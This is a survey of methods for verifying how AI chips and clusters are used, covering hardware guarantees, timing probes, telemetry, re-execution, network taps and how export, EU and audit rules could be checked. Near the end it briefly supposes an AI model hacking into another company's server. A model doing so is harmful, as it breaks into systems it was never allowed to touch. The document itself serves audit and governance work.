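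*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes flexHEG, a design that puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate chip, the "guarantee processor", through which all data and instructions must pass. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a detection system erases the signing keys. The owner can also choose a version that destroys the AI chip.

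Guarantee processors on different chips could exchange signed messages and combine their results. For example, 10,000 devices could each count their own operations, add up the counts, and report to the auditor only that a training run stayed below an agreed total. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source, so that rival states could examine it instead of trusting one manufacturer.

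The guarantee processor could also enforce rules. It could block a large training job that had no licence, or stop the chip if the owner had not installed a required update within, say, three months. Whoever sets the rules could therefore shut down a cluster, which goes well beyond keeping records. Petrie and colleagues describe arrangements in which this power belongs to the chip's owner alone or to a group of states voting together.

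Both proposals are still designs. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and to support only simpler rules. Baker and colleagues think that devices of this general kind could be added to existing chips, although the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip.

### Timing a chip that nobody trusts

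Monfared and colleagues ask what an auditor could learn if the operator had altered both the host and the GPU. In their method, a challenger sends the GPU a computation instead of requesting readings from it, then checks the answer and measures how long it took. If the GPU is busy with other work, the answer arrives late.

| Probe | What the chip must do | Part of the chip it tests |
|---|---|---|
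| Proof of work | Try inputs until one has a hash below a set value | Ordinary arithmetic units and memory |
| Verifiable delay function | Square a number repeatedly, so that each step needs the previous result | Ordinary arithmetic units |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large matrices | Tensor cores, which do most AI arithmetic |
| Memory residency | Hash a large block of data stored on the chip | Memory |

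The challenger can check a matrix product without repeating the multiplication. To test whether A × B = C, it chooses a random vector x and compares A(Bx) with Cx. For the 32,768 × 32,768 matrices used in the tests, a full multiplication takes about 7 × 10^13 operations, while running this check five times takes about 3.2 × 10^10, roughly 2,200 times fewer. Each check misses a wrong answer at most half the time, so all five miss it at most once in 32.

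Monfared and colleagues ran the first two probes on a T4, an older NVIDIA chip, and the other two on an H100. Language models running at the same time delayed the answers. For proof of work and the matrix puzzle, larger models caused longer delays.

Proof-of-work timings vary widely because the chip searches at random. Their standard deviation is as large as their average, so the average of n timings has a relative error of about 1/√n. The challenger needs about 400 solutions to detect a 10% slowdown with a margin of two standard errors. Repeated squaring needs fewer timings because they are much more predictable.

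The memory probe gave the clearest result. The challenger fills 60 of the H100's 80 GB of memory with random data and later sends a nonce at an unpredictable moment. To answer, the chip must hash the data with the nonce, reading the data in an order that nobody can work out in advance. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for a model, the chip must fetch it over a slower link. In 550 tests, this added more than 350 milliseconds. The delay revealed that a model with 72 billion weights had pushed part of the data off the chip.

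In a ten-minute comparison, the memory probe had almost no effect on power use or on the speed of the language model sharing the chip, while the other three probes used noticeable power and slowed the model. But the memory probe occupied 60 GB throughout, so it best suits chips that the operator has declared idle, because a chip serving a large model needs that memory for permitted work. Even on an idle chip, the remaining 20 GB could hold a smaller job.

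A schedule with the same chance of a challenge in every second, as in Shavit's design, would also be safer, because the time since the last challenge would not help the operator predict the next. Monfared and colleagues instead wait a random time of up to 120 seconds, with every length equally likely, though they found no practical advantage in other schedules. Under theirs, the chance of another challenge within ten seconds is only 8% just after a challenge, but after 110 seconds without one, the next is certain to come within ten.

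These experiments show that the timings differ, but they don't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Monfared and colleagues leave the choice of thresholds to future work. A delay shows that another workload was using the chip, but not whether that workload was training or inference.

The operator might also pass the challenge to another chip. Small rounding differences in the answers can identify the GPU model, but not the individual GPU, so a second H100 could reply for the first. A signature made with the key in the chip's fuses would help here.

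NVIDIA (2025) warns that CUDA events, which Monfared and colleagues use to time some of their probes, are inaccurate on systems that use confidential computing. Those systems also don't support the direct transfers from the network to GPU memory that the memory probe relies on. An auditor would have to time the answers with an outside clock and send the challenges by another route.

### What the readings give away

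A genuine record can reveal more than the auditor needs. The counters that *Wave* uses to check claims about a model's size would also give a competitor the dimensions of the model's layers, and so part of its design. Flare's logs contain those dimensions directly. Power traces are less specific, but a competitor could use them to see how long a training step takes and how much time goes to communication, and so how efficiently a company trains.

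The nine NVML readings are content-agnostic, meaning that they measure how hard a chip worked without recording what it worked on, but they can still be sensitive. Memory use puts an upper limit on how large the model on a chip can be, since 60 GB can hold at most 30 billion two-byte weights. Across a whole cluster, the daily rise and fall in utilisation could show how many customers a service has. If thousands of chips suddenly switched to a steady, heavy load, a rival company or state could guess that a major training run had begun.

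### Adding up profiles without seeing them

McDougall and colleagues built Penrose for chip designers who want to know how customers use their GPUs without learning which customer ran what. Each GPU measures one kernel in 10,000, and the starting point changes at random every ten minutes. This slowed 154 AI programs tested on A100s by 0.045% on average, although a few short ones slowed by up to 7%. Measuring one kernel in 1,000 raised the average slowdown to 7.55%.

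The GPU sorts its measurements into a histogram, which might show how many kernels used each level of memory bandwidth. After 10,000 measurements, or about 50 minutes, it encrypts the histogram and sends it through Tor, a network that hides the sender's address. One server adds up the encrypted histograms from many users, and the chip designer's server decrypts only the totals.

Paillier encryption makes this possible. It encrypts a count c as

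Enc(c) = g^c × r^n mod n²,

where g and n are public and r is a new random number each time. Multiplying two encrypted counts gives

Enc(c₁) × Enc(c₂) = g^(c₁ + c₂) × (r₁r₂)^n mod n²,

which is an encryption of their sum. If one GPU sends an encrypted 3 and another an encrypted 5, the product decrypts to 8, and neither server has seen the 3 or the 5.

Penrose groups the histograms by program, identifying each program by a fingerprint of the order in which its kernels ran rather than by its name. It matched over 95% of programs correctly. In a test on 32 A100s, the histograms differed from complete measurements by 1.12% on average, and the larger errors affected only kernels that took very little time. In a simulation of 100,000 GPUs running 2,000 programs, Penrose covered more than 99% of the kernels within 8 to 24 hours.

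Penrose would need changes before an auditor could use it, because it hides which operator sent the data. One possibility is to add up each operator's histograms separately and give the totals to the auditor, who would see a profile of the whole cluster but not of any one chip. If undeclared training made up only 0.1% of the kernels, its effect on the overall profile could be smaller than the sampling error. Separate totals for each fingerprint would help, because an undeclared program would appear as a new fingerprint even if it made up a small share of the kernels. But Penrose lets developers mix a secret value into their programs' fingerprints, so the auditor would have to know these values to recognise declared programs.

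A more serious obstacle is that Penrose assumes that all participants follow the rules and that the two servers don't share information. A dishonest operator could submit invented histograms, and the encryption would make them harder to notice. McDougall and colleagues consider cryptographic proofs that the hidden values are valid, but find them too slow. They also suggest hardware attestation, which would help only if the chip could sign its counters.

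### Choosing how much to share

Adding random noise to a record can protect secrets, but McDougall and colleagues found that it damaged their detailed histograms too much. In an audit, noise would also make small violations easier to hide. The auditor can instead ask for less data, but will then be able to answer fewer questions.

| What the auditor receives | What it can help to check | What it may reveal |
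|---|---|---|
| Counters for each kernel | Class and amount of work, size of the model | Dimensions of the model's layers |
| Nine readings a second from each sampled chip | Whether the chip was busy, class of work | Memory use, timing of training runs, customer demand |
| A label for each sampled window | Share of time spent on each class of work | How the operator divides its chips between training and inference |
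| One total for the whole cluster | Whether the operator stayed below a limit | Very little beyond the answer |

The options in the lower rows require more trust in the equipment. If a sealed device on the server runs the classifier and sends out only labels, the auditor must know that the device runs the agreed program on genuine readings. In return, the operator discloses far less. For a sample of 3,000 windows, each 30 seconds long, it discloses 3,000 labels instead of 810,000 values from the nine readings.

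Labels alone are not enough to resolve a false alarm. The operator could keep the full records of all sampled windows and open to the auditor only those the classifier flagged. At Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate, that would be about 3% of an honest operator's sample. The auditor would then need proof that the operator had not changed those records.

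## Tying samples to declared work by commitment and re-execution

Telemetry can show that a chip was probably serving a model, but not which model it was, what data it used or whose requests it processed. An operator that declares an approved model and runs a forbidden one of the same size would probably produce very similar power readings. The auditor therefore also needs the operator's own records of the work and a way to verify them.

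Researchers have proposed several systems for this, and most follow the same procedure:

1. The operator keeps complete records of its work and gives the auditor a commitment to each one at the time. A commitment is a hash, a short code computed from the data. If the operator later changes the record, its hash no longer matches.
2. The auditor later picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The operator produces the records that belong to them. If a record is missing or has the wrong hash, the operator has failed the check.
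4. A trusted facility runs the recorded work again and compares the results.

A matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the record since the operator committed to it. The record could have been false from the start, and the fourth step tests for this.

### Shavit's weight snapshots

Shavit applies this procedure to training. The chip's firmware takes random snapshots of the weights in memory, sends each one to the operator's storage, and computes a hash of it. The chip either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the auditor trusts. In the second case, the chip can't resume work until the server confirms receipt.

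Two different training runs would practically never produce the same snapshot by chance, because there are far more than 2^1,000,000 possible snapshots even if each weight is rounded to a single bit.

A snapshot on its own reveals little about the run it came from, so the operator has to keep a transcript of each run. The transcript contains the settings and code, the training data in order, and checkpoints (copies of all the weights, saved at intervals). For each snapshot, the operator gives the auditor hashes of the matching transcript. Small, permitted runs need transcripts too, because the auditor can't tell from a snapshot how large the run was.

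Inspectors then visit a random sample of chips to make sure that the operator has reported their snapshots. With a snapshot every ten days on average, as before, and a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end, the number of inspections a year is

ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.95q),

where q is the share of the chips that the run would occupy for a year. The table gives Shavit's results for H100s. The last three rows are projections for larger models trained like Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind published in 2022.

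| Training run | Operations | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Inspections a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 × 10^23 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |
| 10 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10^28 | – | 58 |

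Faster chips increase these numbers, because the same run then occupies fewer chips. For a world with 10 million chips three times as fast as the H100, Shavit estimates that catching a run of about 10^25 operations would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

The firmware also has to find the weights in memory, and different programs store them in different places. Chips that run climate models or other scientific programs have no weights to save. Shavit would exempt some chips from logging until there is a reliable way to recognise large-scale training, so the guarantee would not cover those chips. Workload classification from telemetry could help by showing whether an exempt chip appears to be training a model.

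### Re-running part of a training run

Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original. Shavit instead builds on Proof-of-Learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for proving who trained a model. The auditor picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, k training steps apart. The facility starts from the first checkpoint, W_i, repeats the k steps with the recorded data, and obtains its own version of the second, W′_(i+k). The segment passes if

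‖W_(i+k) − W′_(i+k)‖ < ε,

meaning that the distance between the recorded and recomputed weights is below a small tolerance ε.

A hypothetical run of 10^26 operations, with 100,000 steps and a checkpoint every 100 steps, would consist of 1,000 segments. Repeating one segment would take 1,000 chips about 2.9 days at 4 × 10^14 operations per second each. Repeating ten randomly chosen segments would take 1% of the original run's computation, but if all ten pass, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of the segments are false.

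Shorter segments lower that limit much further for the same amount of computing. With a checkpoint at every step, the auditor could repeat 1,000 separate steps and lower it to 0.3%. But the operator would have to store 100,000 checkpoints, and each may take up terabytes.

A more basic problem is that other researchers have found ways to make false transcripts pass the original Proof-of-Learning test. An audit is harder still, because the operator knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the training itself. Shavit suggests several partial defences:

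- The rules can require every run to start from random weights generated from a short, recorded seed. The operator then can't report one long run as several short ones.
- The operator can commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. This is difficult in reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during the run.
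- The auditor can keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

None of these amounts to a proof of security, and Shavit leaves finding an efficient and provably secure test to future research.

### Hashing the traffic of a whole cluster

Shavit's scheme depends on the firmware in every chip. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes collecting the evidence from network cables instead, so that rival states could use the system with existing chips and without trusting each other's hardware. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable and hashes it. The auditor receives only the hashes, and the operator stores the original data.

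*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes such a device for the links between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes the contents of every message. It also resets unused fields and evens out the timing, to stop the operator from using them to send hidden signals. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends to the auditor, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that no secrets are leaving with them. The device is still a design that needs testing in hardware.

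Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token in each, and the cluster sends an answer of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The operator keeps an index of which answers each hash covers, so when the auditor picks that hash, the operator can send both requests and both answers to the facility. The facility regenerates the answers and rebuilds the 150 packets.

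Hashing each token separately would expose the model's output to the auditor. A model has a vocabulary of around 200,000 tokens, so the auditor could hash every possible packet in advance and look for matches. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

The operator also has to store the original traffic. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second at 200 bytes per token, would send out up to 1,260 petabytes a year. Most of this is repeated formatting that the operator could compress. Even uncompressed, it would fit on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

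For re-execution, Shavit proposes a neutral cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever agree on one set of chips. The alternative is three small clusters inside the operator's building, one trusted by the operator, one by the auditor and one by a third party. All three receive the same data, and a verdict leaves the building only if all three produce the same one.

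The fast chips in these clusters don't need to be trustworthy. A simple, well-tested device gives each chip the recorded inputs and compares the chip's output with the recorded result. Because the device withholds that result from the chip, a tampered chip can't simply copy it.

### What network taps would cost

Taps on the outside links are cheap because a model's answers are small compared with the work that produces them. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that a group of 256 H100s sends out about 385,000 tokens a second. At 250 bytes each, this is 0.77 gigabits a second, or roughly 600 gigabits a second for a data centre with 200,000 chips. Even if the real traffic were 100 times greater, the equipment to hash it would cost about $885,000. Colossus 1, the xAI data centre Cankaya uses for comparison, cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would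 add just under 0.01% to the cost.

Traffic between the chips is far heavier. The links connecting one such group to others can carry 204.8 terabits a second, about 270,000 times the group's estimated outside traffic. At full capacity, a day's traffic would fill 2.2 exabytes. Storing only the hashes would not be enough, because the operator would still have to keep the original data or reproduce it exactly when challenged.

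Cankaya therefore suggests putting a splitter on every link and recording one link at a time, chosen at random. A sample of 0.01% of the traffic amounts to about 20 gigabits a second, which a single processor can handle. The equipment would cost around $25,000 per group, or 0.2% of the group's share of the data centre's cost. Tapping links deeper inside the network would raise that percentage to as much as 1.5%, partly because some cables and connectors would need replacing.

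Even a tiny sample can be useful, because the data that chips exchange during training is as distinctive as a snapshot of the weights. The operator can't predict which data the auditor will record, and the facility can check that sample by repeating a small part of the declared run.

Taps on the storage network would show when the cluster loads a model or saves a checkpoint. Cankaya estimates that they would add 0.3 to 0.5% to the data centre's cost in the main text, and 0.6 to 0.75% in an appendix. The listed parts add up to $35,000 to $60,000 per group, which fits the lower range.

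A glass splitter can't tap copper cables, which often connect chips in the same rack. Google connects more than 9,000 TPUs in a single group, so a leading company's entire training run could take place inside one group, without sending any traffic through the taps between groups. For such clusters, the auditor would have to rely on the storage links and the links to the outside.

### How many records to challenge

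Cankaya uses a hypothetical cluster of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. If the operator has falsified the records of 0.1% of them, there are 17 million false records. By the sampling formula given earlier, the auditor finds at least one with the following probabilities:

- 100 challenges: 9.5%
- 300 challenges: 26%
- 1,000 challenges: 63%
- 3,000 challenges: 95%

The last option checks only one answer in 5.7 million. The auditor could also spread the 3,000 challenges over a month, at 100 a day, but this gives a 95% chance of detection only if the operator falsifies records throughout the month. If the operator falsifies records on a single day, the chance is 9.5%.

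At this sampling rate, even very slow methods are practical. A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator prove the result of a computation without revealing the model or the data, so nobody needs a trusted facility. Cankaya cites a system that takes 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. With 100 chips dedicated to this, the operator could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed that day, one could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.028% of records were false. Such proofs currently use whole-number arithmetic, so they don't exactly reproduce the arithmetic of AI chips.

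All these percentages refer to records of answers and put no direct limit on the share of computing. A hidden training run answers no requests, so it could occupy thousands of chips without adding a record to the 17 billion.

### When an honest re-run gives a different result

AI chips round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. A large model performs billions of such sums, and a different chip, software version or number of simultaneous requests can change the order of the additions within them.

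A tolerance such as Shavit's ε allows for these differences, but it is hard to set one that excludes false records without failing honest operators. The differences grow as training continues, which is another reason to repeat only short segments.

For inference, Cankaya and colleagues calculate how much data an operator could still leak. They take from earlier research that a good statistical check still lets an operator hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes the operator controls every answer, but they still consider data hidden in tokens by far the largest remaining leak through their device.

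The leak would close if the facility could reproduce each answer exactly. Cankaya argues that this is possible without slowing the operator's work much, as long as the operator avoids programs in which the order of additions depends on which part of the chip finishes first. The operator also has to record the chip model, exact weights, software versions, how it split the model across chips, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Of these, only the batch size changes while a service is running. With this information, software on an ordinary processor can imitate the original chip's rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion weights, though the software is not yet optimised for speed.

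Even then, a mismatch would not prove cheating, since it could come from a hardware error or a mistake in the recorded settings. Cankaya treats a missing record as an immediate failure, but a mismatch in the re-run only as grounds for investigation. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, and tests on honest clusters would have to measure how often mismatches occur.

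### Other ways out of the cluster

The hashes are a complete record only if all communication passes through a tap. An operator that controls the building could run a hidden cable, send signals by radio or through the power lines, or have someone carry out a disk. Cankaya therefore assumes that guards and sensors monitor the building and that inspectors check a random sample of the equipment.

Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep hidden signals below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. A short but valuable result, such as the answer to a military question, could still leak out in seconds. Instructions can also reach the cluster easily, because the tap design does not restrict what people write in their requests.

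Encryption can create another gap. The operator can normally store its keys and decrypt the recorded traffic for the facility later, but confidential computing may hide the keys even from the operator. The hashes would then be of data that nobody can read. An agreement would have to require unencrypted traffic on the tapped links or specify another way to check those chips.

### Looking for work that left no record

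Outside taps can catch the results of hidden work as they leave, but they can't show that no hidden work took place. To address this, Cankaya adds one check on the chips' memory and another on their computing capacity.

The memory check times the machine's answers, like the probe that Monfared and colleagues tested, but the auditor can ask for randomly chosen pieces of the declared model. The check could therefore work on busy chips, which have no memory to spare for a block of random data. Reading from a server's own memory takes 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching from another server takes one to two microseconds. But nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can use this timing difference to tell the memory of neighbouring servers apart.

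The auditor can also fill all the memory with random data and then check that the data is there. This leaves no room for a hidden model and erases anything previously stored. For a whole group of servers, it would take tens of minutes, or hours if it includes their disks. A hidden training run would lose its progress unless the operator had saved a copy elsewhere, and a tap on the storage network could detect the operator reloading that copy.

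Resource accounting compares the recorded work with what the chips could have done. If each chip in a 100,000-chip cluster can produce 2,000 tokens a second, but the records account for only 60% of that output over a year, the remaining capacity equals 40,000 chips working all year. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, those chips could carry out 5 × 10^26 operations, enough for five training runs of 10^26 operations each. Re-execution makes the comparison more reliable because it shows how long the declared work should have taken.

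### What telemetry adds

A gap of 40% may be innocent, since demand for a service falls at night and operators keep spare chips. The records can't show whether the chips with no recorded work were idle, but power readings can. For each sampled window, the auditor can compare a chip's telemetry with the records for that chip and time.

| | The records list work on the chip | The records list no work |
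|---|---|---|
| The chip was busy | Check whether the class and amount of work match | Ask the operator to explain the activity |
| The chip was idle | The work ran elsewhere, or the record is false | Count the window as idle |

The top right cell, where a chip is active but has no recorded work, is the most valuable to an auditor, because random challenges test only existing records and so can't detect unrecorded work. The auditor also doesn't need a sophisticated classifier to notice a chip drawing 600 watts with no recorded work. Some of these cases will have harmless causes, such as hardware tests or jobs that crashed before producing any output, so the operator should commit to records of those too.

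Matching samples to declared work also requires records of which chips ran the work and when. The taps at the edge of a data centre don't show which chip produced an answer, so the operator would have to supply an index of this information and commit to it as well. The telemetry readings should come from the auditor's own meters where possible.

Telemetry is less helpful when a chip does declared and hidden work at the same time. Even when re-execution has established how much energy the declared work uses, Kimpson and colleagues' bound allows hidden work of up to 34% of the chip's capacity. A monitor trained on the normal power pattern of the declared work might do better. Re-execution could help supply the clean reference recording it needs, because the facility could measure a chip's power while the chip repeats the declared job and no hidden training can be running on it. The auditor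 would first have to test whether recordings from the facility's chips are close enough to those from the cluster's chips, since Kimpson and colleagues took their references from the same chip that they later monitored.

The auditor can also use flagged windows to decide which records to challenge first. Some challenges should still be random, because an operator may learn which readings get flagged.

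## Which rules sampled records could help to verify

Several laws already depend on facts about large clusters, such as how much computation went into a model or whose programs ran on a chip. Hardware records are good evidence for some of these facts and nearly useless for others.

### Training-compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that total or learning that it will do so. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

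The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations, but it has mostly disappeared from federal rules. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the executive order that required companies to report training runs of this size. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that in November 2026 the Commerce Department also removed an export control on model weights, which would have covered unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, still uses the threshold to define the frontier models whose developers must publish safety information and report critical incidents.

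No meter measures this total directly, so someone has to estimate it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines describe two methods. One starts from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × running time × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved.

The other method starts from the model. For an ordinary language model, it multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by six.

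Suppose a developer trains a model for 60 days on 5,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. If the chips achieve 40% of that speed, the total is 1.04 × 10^25 operations and the duties apply, but at 35% the total is 9.1 × 10^24 and they don't. An auditor can establish the number of chips and the running time quite well from job records and power readings. The share of peak speed is harder to establish, because a chip can report 95% utilisation while achieving 35% of its peak speed. To measure it, the auditor would need detailed counters from random windows, or a log of matrix sizes like the one Flare keeps.

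The second method cross-checks the first. If the developer says that the model has 100 billion weights and saw 10 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 10^24 operations. At that total, 5,000 chips working for 60 days would have achieved only 23% of their peak speed, and the auditor would want the developer to explain why.

The legal meaning of training is also broader than the physical one. Under the recitals of the AI Act, generating synthetic training data counts towards the training compute total. An auditor relying on a classifier that correctly labels this work as inference would leave it out. California's threshold includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the auditor may have to add up several runs that took place months apart. Ten models trained with 10^25 operations each use as much chip-time as one trained with 10^26, and the auditor can't tell from a sample of windows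 which runs contributed to which model. To establish that, the auditor would need the developer to commit to its checkpoints and job records as it made them.

Random sampling is more useful for checking that a declaration is complete. On the earlier example cluster, a few hundred clean windows from a reliable test would rule out an undeclared run of 10^25 operations.

### Chips that foreign companies rent

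The newest US rule limits who may use advanced chips, regardless of what they use them for. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced it on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027.

A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A company counts as being from a country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. BIS calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the limit corresponds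 to 758 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate of about 750. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s could carry out 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, just under the EU threshold.

Job and billing records show how many chips a customer had, but not who owns the customer or whom it was working for. This matters because the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for companies in the restricted countries, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. If a start-up in Singapore trains a model for a Chinese company, the telemetry looks the same as if the start-up had trained the model for itself.

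BIS therefore relies on customer checks. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the bureau expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the exporter is presumed to know of a violation if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information. An audit of telemetry needs a similar rule for missing records, as the discussion of sampling showed.

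Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability. A supplier that received telemetry suggesting a violation might therefore need a licence for its next delivery, even if the evidence was only statistical.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a change of use after delivery can require a licence, even if the company holding the chips took no part in the original sale. Data centres that already exceeded the limit when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. An auditor would need allocation records for the whole period, not just a single check at delivery, to see when a customer crossed the limit.

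Sampling would work better for an older rule that WilmerHale describes. The rule applies when a restricted company is the exclusive or main remote user of a data centre, using more than half of the centre's total computing. Suppose the auditor takes 1,000 random samples, each of one chip at one moment, weighted by computing power, and the company was using the chip in 430 of them. Its share of the computing is then between about 40% and 46%, with 95% confidence. This assumes that the job records correctly identify the company.

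The type of work matters for only one part of the new rule. Data centres don't need a licence to provide computing for systems used only to recommend products or content, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. A language model that generates text would not qualify. The auditor would need a classifier that distinguishes recommendation systems from generative models, but the classifiers in the main experiments were trained to distinguish training from inference. *Wave*, which distinguishes families of inference work, comes closest, but it needs detailed counters.

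The rule also requires licences for deliveries to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for recipients headquartered in the United States. Holland & Knight adds that the United Arab Emirates has its own licence requirement. To check compliance, the auditor has to establish where each chip is and who received it. Fleet Intelligence can help with the location. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use. If a site reported 2,000 chips but drew enough power for 10,000, inspectors would have good reason to visit.

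The remote-access rule may not survive in its present form. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that cloud computing capacity was outside its export regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the new rule, because Congress has not passed a bill that would provide it. TecnoAndroid reports that NVIDIA supports giving the rule an explicit basis in legislation.

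### Runs split across providers

A developer could rent chips from several cloud companies so that none of them sees a large run. Seferis and Fist (2025) call this compute structuring, after the banking term for splitting a large deposit into smaller ones to avoid a report. They think authorities could probably detect compute structuring.

If a developer divided a run of 10^26 operations equally among ten cloud companies, each would see a customer using about 790 H100s for a year. To recognise the run, someone would have to collect each customer's ultimate owner, rental dates and hours of training from all ten companies, then add up the hours for each owner. Many honest customers also rent from several providers, so finding the same owner at several companies would be a reason to ask questions, not proof of a violation.

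Physical records could help to separate the honest cases from the others. Sites that train one model together should have regular traffic between them. If they exchange results at every step, their power draw should also share a rhythm, which would be weaker if they exchanged results less often. An auditor could look for this rhythm by comparing power readings that the sites took at the same time, though none of the experiments described earlier tested this.

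BIS addresses part of the problem by adding up the computing power of linked data centres. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A restricted company could still use 700 H100s in each of six unconnected data centres, 4,200 in total, and stay under the limit at every site. The definition includes digital links, so the six might count as one if the company used them for a single training run. Traffic records would then be the main evidence of the links. Morrison Foerster considers both the limit and the method of adding up sites important subjects for industry comment, so BIS may still change them.

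### Audits of developers

Illinois SB 315 provides for independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also calls for audits, but it is voluntary. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, NVIDIA, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company promises to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the process.

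Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the document establishes neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says it also has no formal enforcement mechanism. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the administration's AI task force has since met the companies and set a deadline for an external auditor.

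Under the accord, the auditor has to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The auditor can use telemetry to check whether the monitoring covered everything it should have. Suppose a company says it monitors every training run. The auditor picks 300 random windows in which chips were training and checks whether each belongs to a run on the company's list of monitored runs. If all of them do, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the training took place without monitoring.

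This does not show whether the monitoring would detect a dangerous model. The companies also promise to prevent their models from hacking into technical systems, and chip readings are poor evidence of whether they keep that promise. A model breaking into another company's server produces tokens the same way as one answering a customer's question. An auditor would learn much more from records of the model's actions and the network connections it opened.

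### An international limit on training

No agreement between states currently limits the size of training runs. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, but neither step restricts training.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for such agreements. They divide the work of enforcement into three tasks:

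- Make sure that monitored facilities don't violate the agreement.
- Track new chips from the factory into monitored facilities.
- Find existing chips that nobody has declared.

Sampled records help mainly with the first task. For that task, seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, but only four include monitoring devices outside the chips and only three include re-running declared work.

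Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a lower limit on computation would not in itself weaken the monitoring of declared facilities, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. It would mainly make monitoring more expensive, since more operators could break the rule. Their argument is reasonable if inspectors monitor every chip continuously, but an auditor who relies on samples needs many more clean windows as the limit falls. Even a very small false-alarm rate would then produce many flags to investigate.

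Koopmanschap and Barten propose that a facility switch off its chips if the auditor can't establish what it is doing, with continuous checks that the chips stay off. Power meters suit this because the auditor only needs to confirm that the chips are drawing no power. But a shutdown also stops all the operator's permitted work, so states would probably accept an agreement more readily if monitoring let that work continue.

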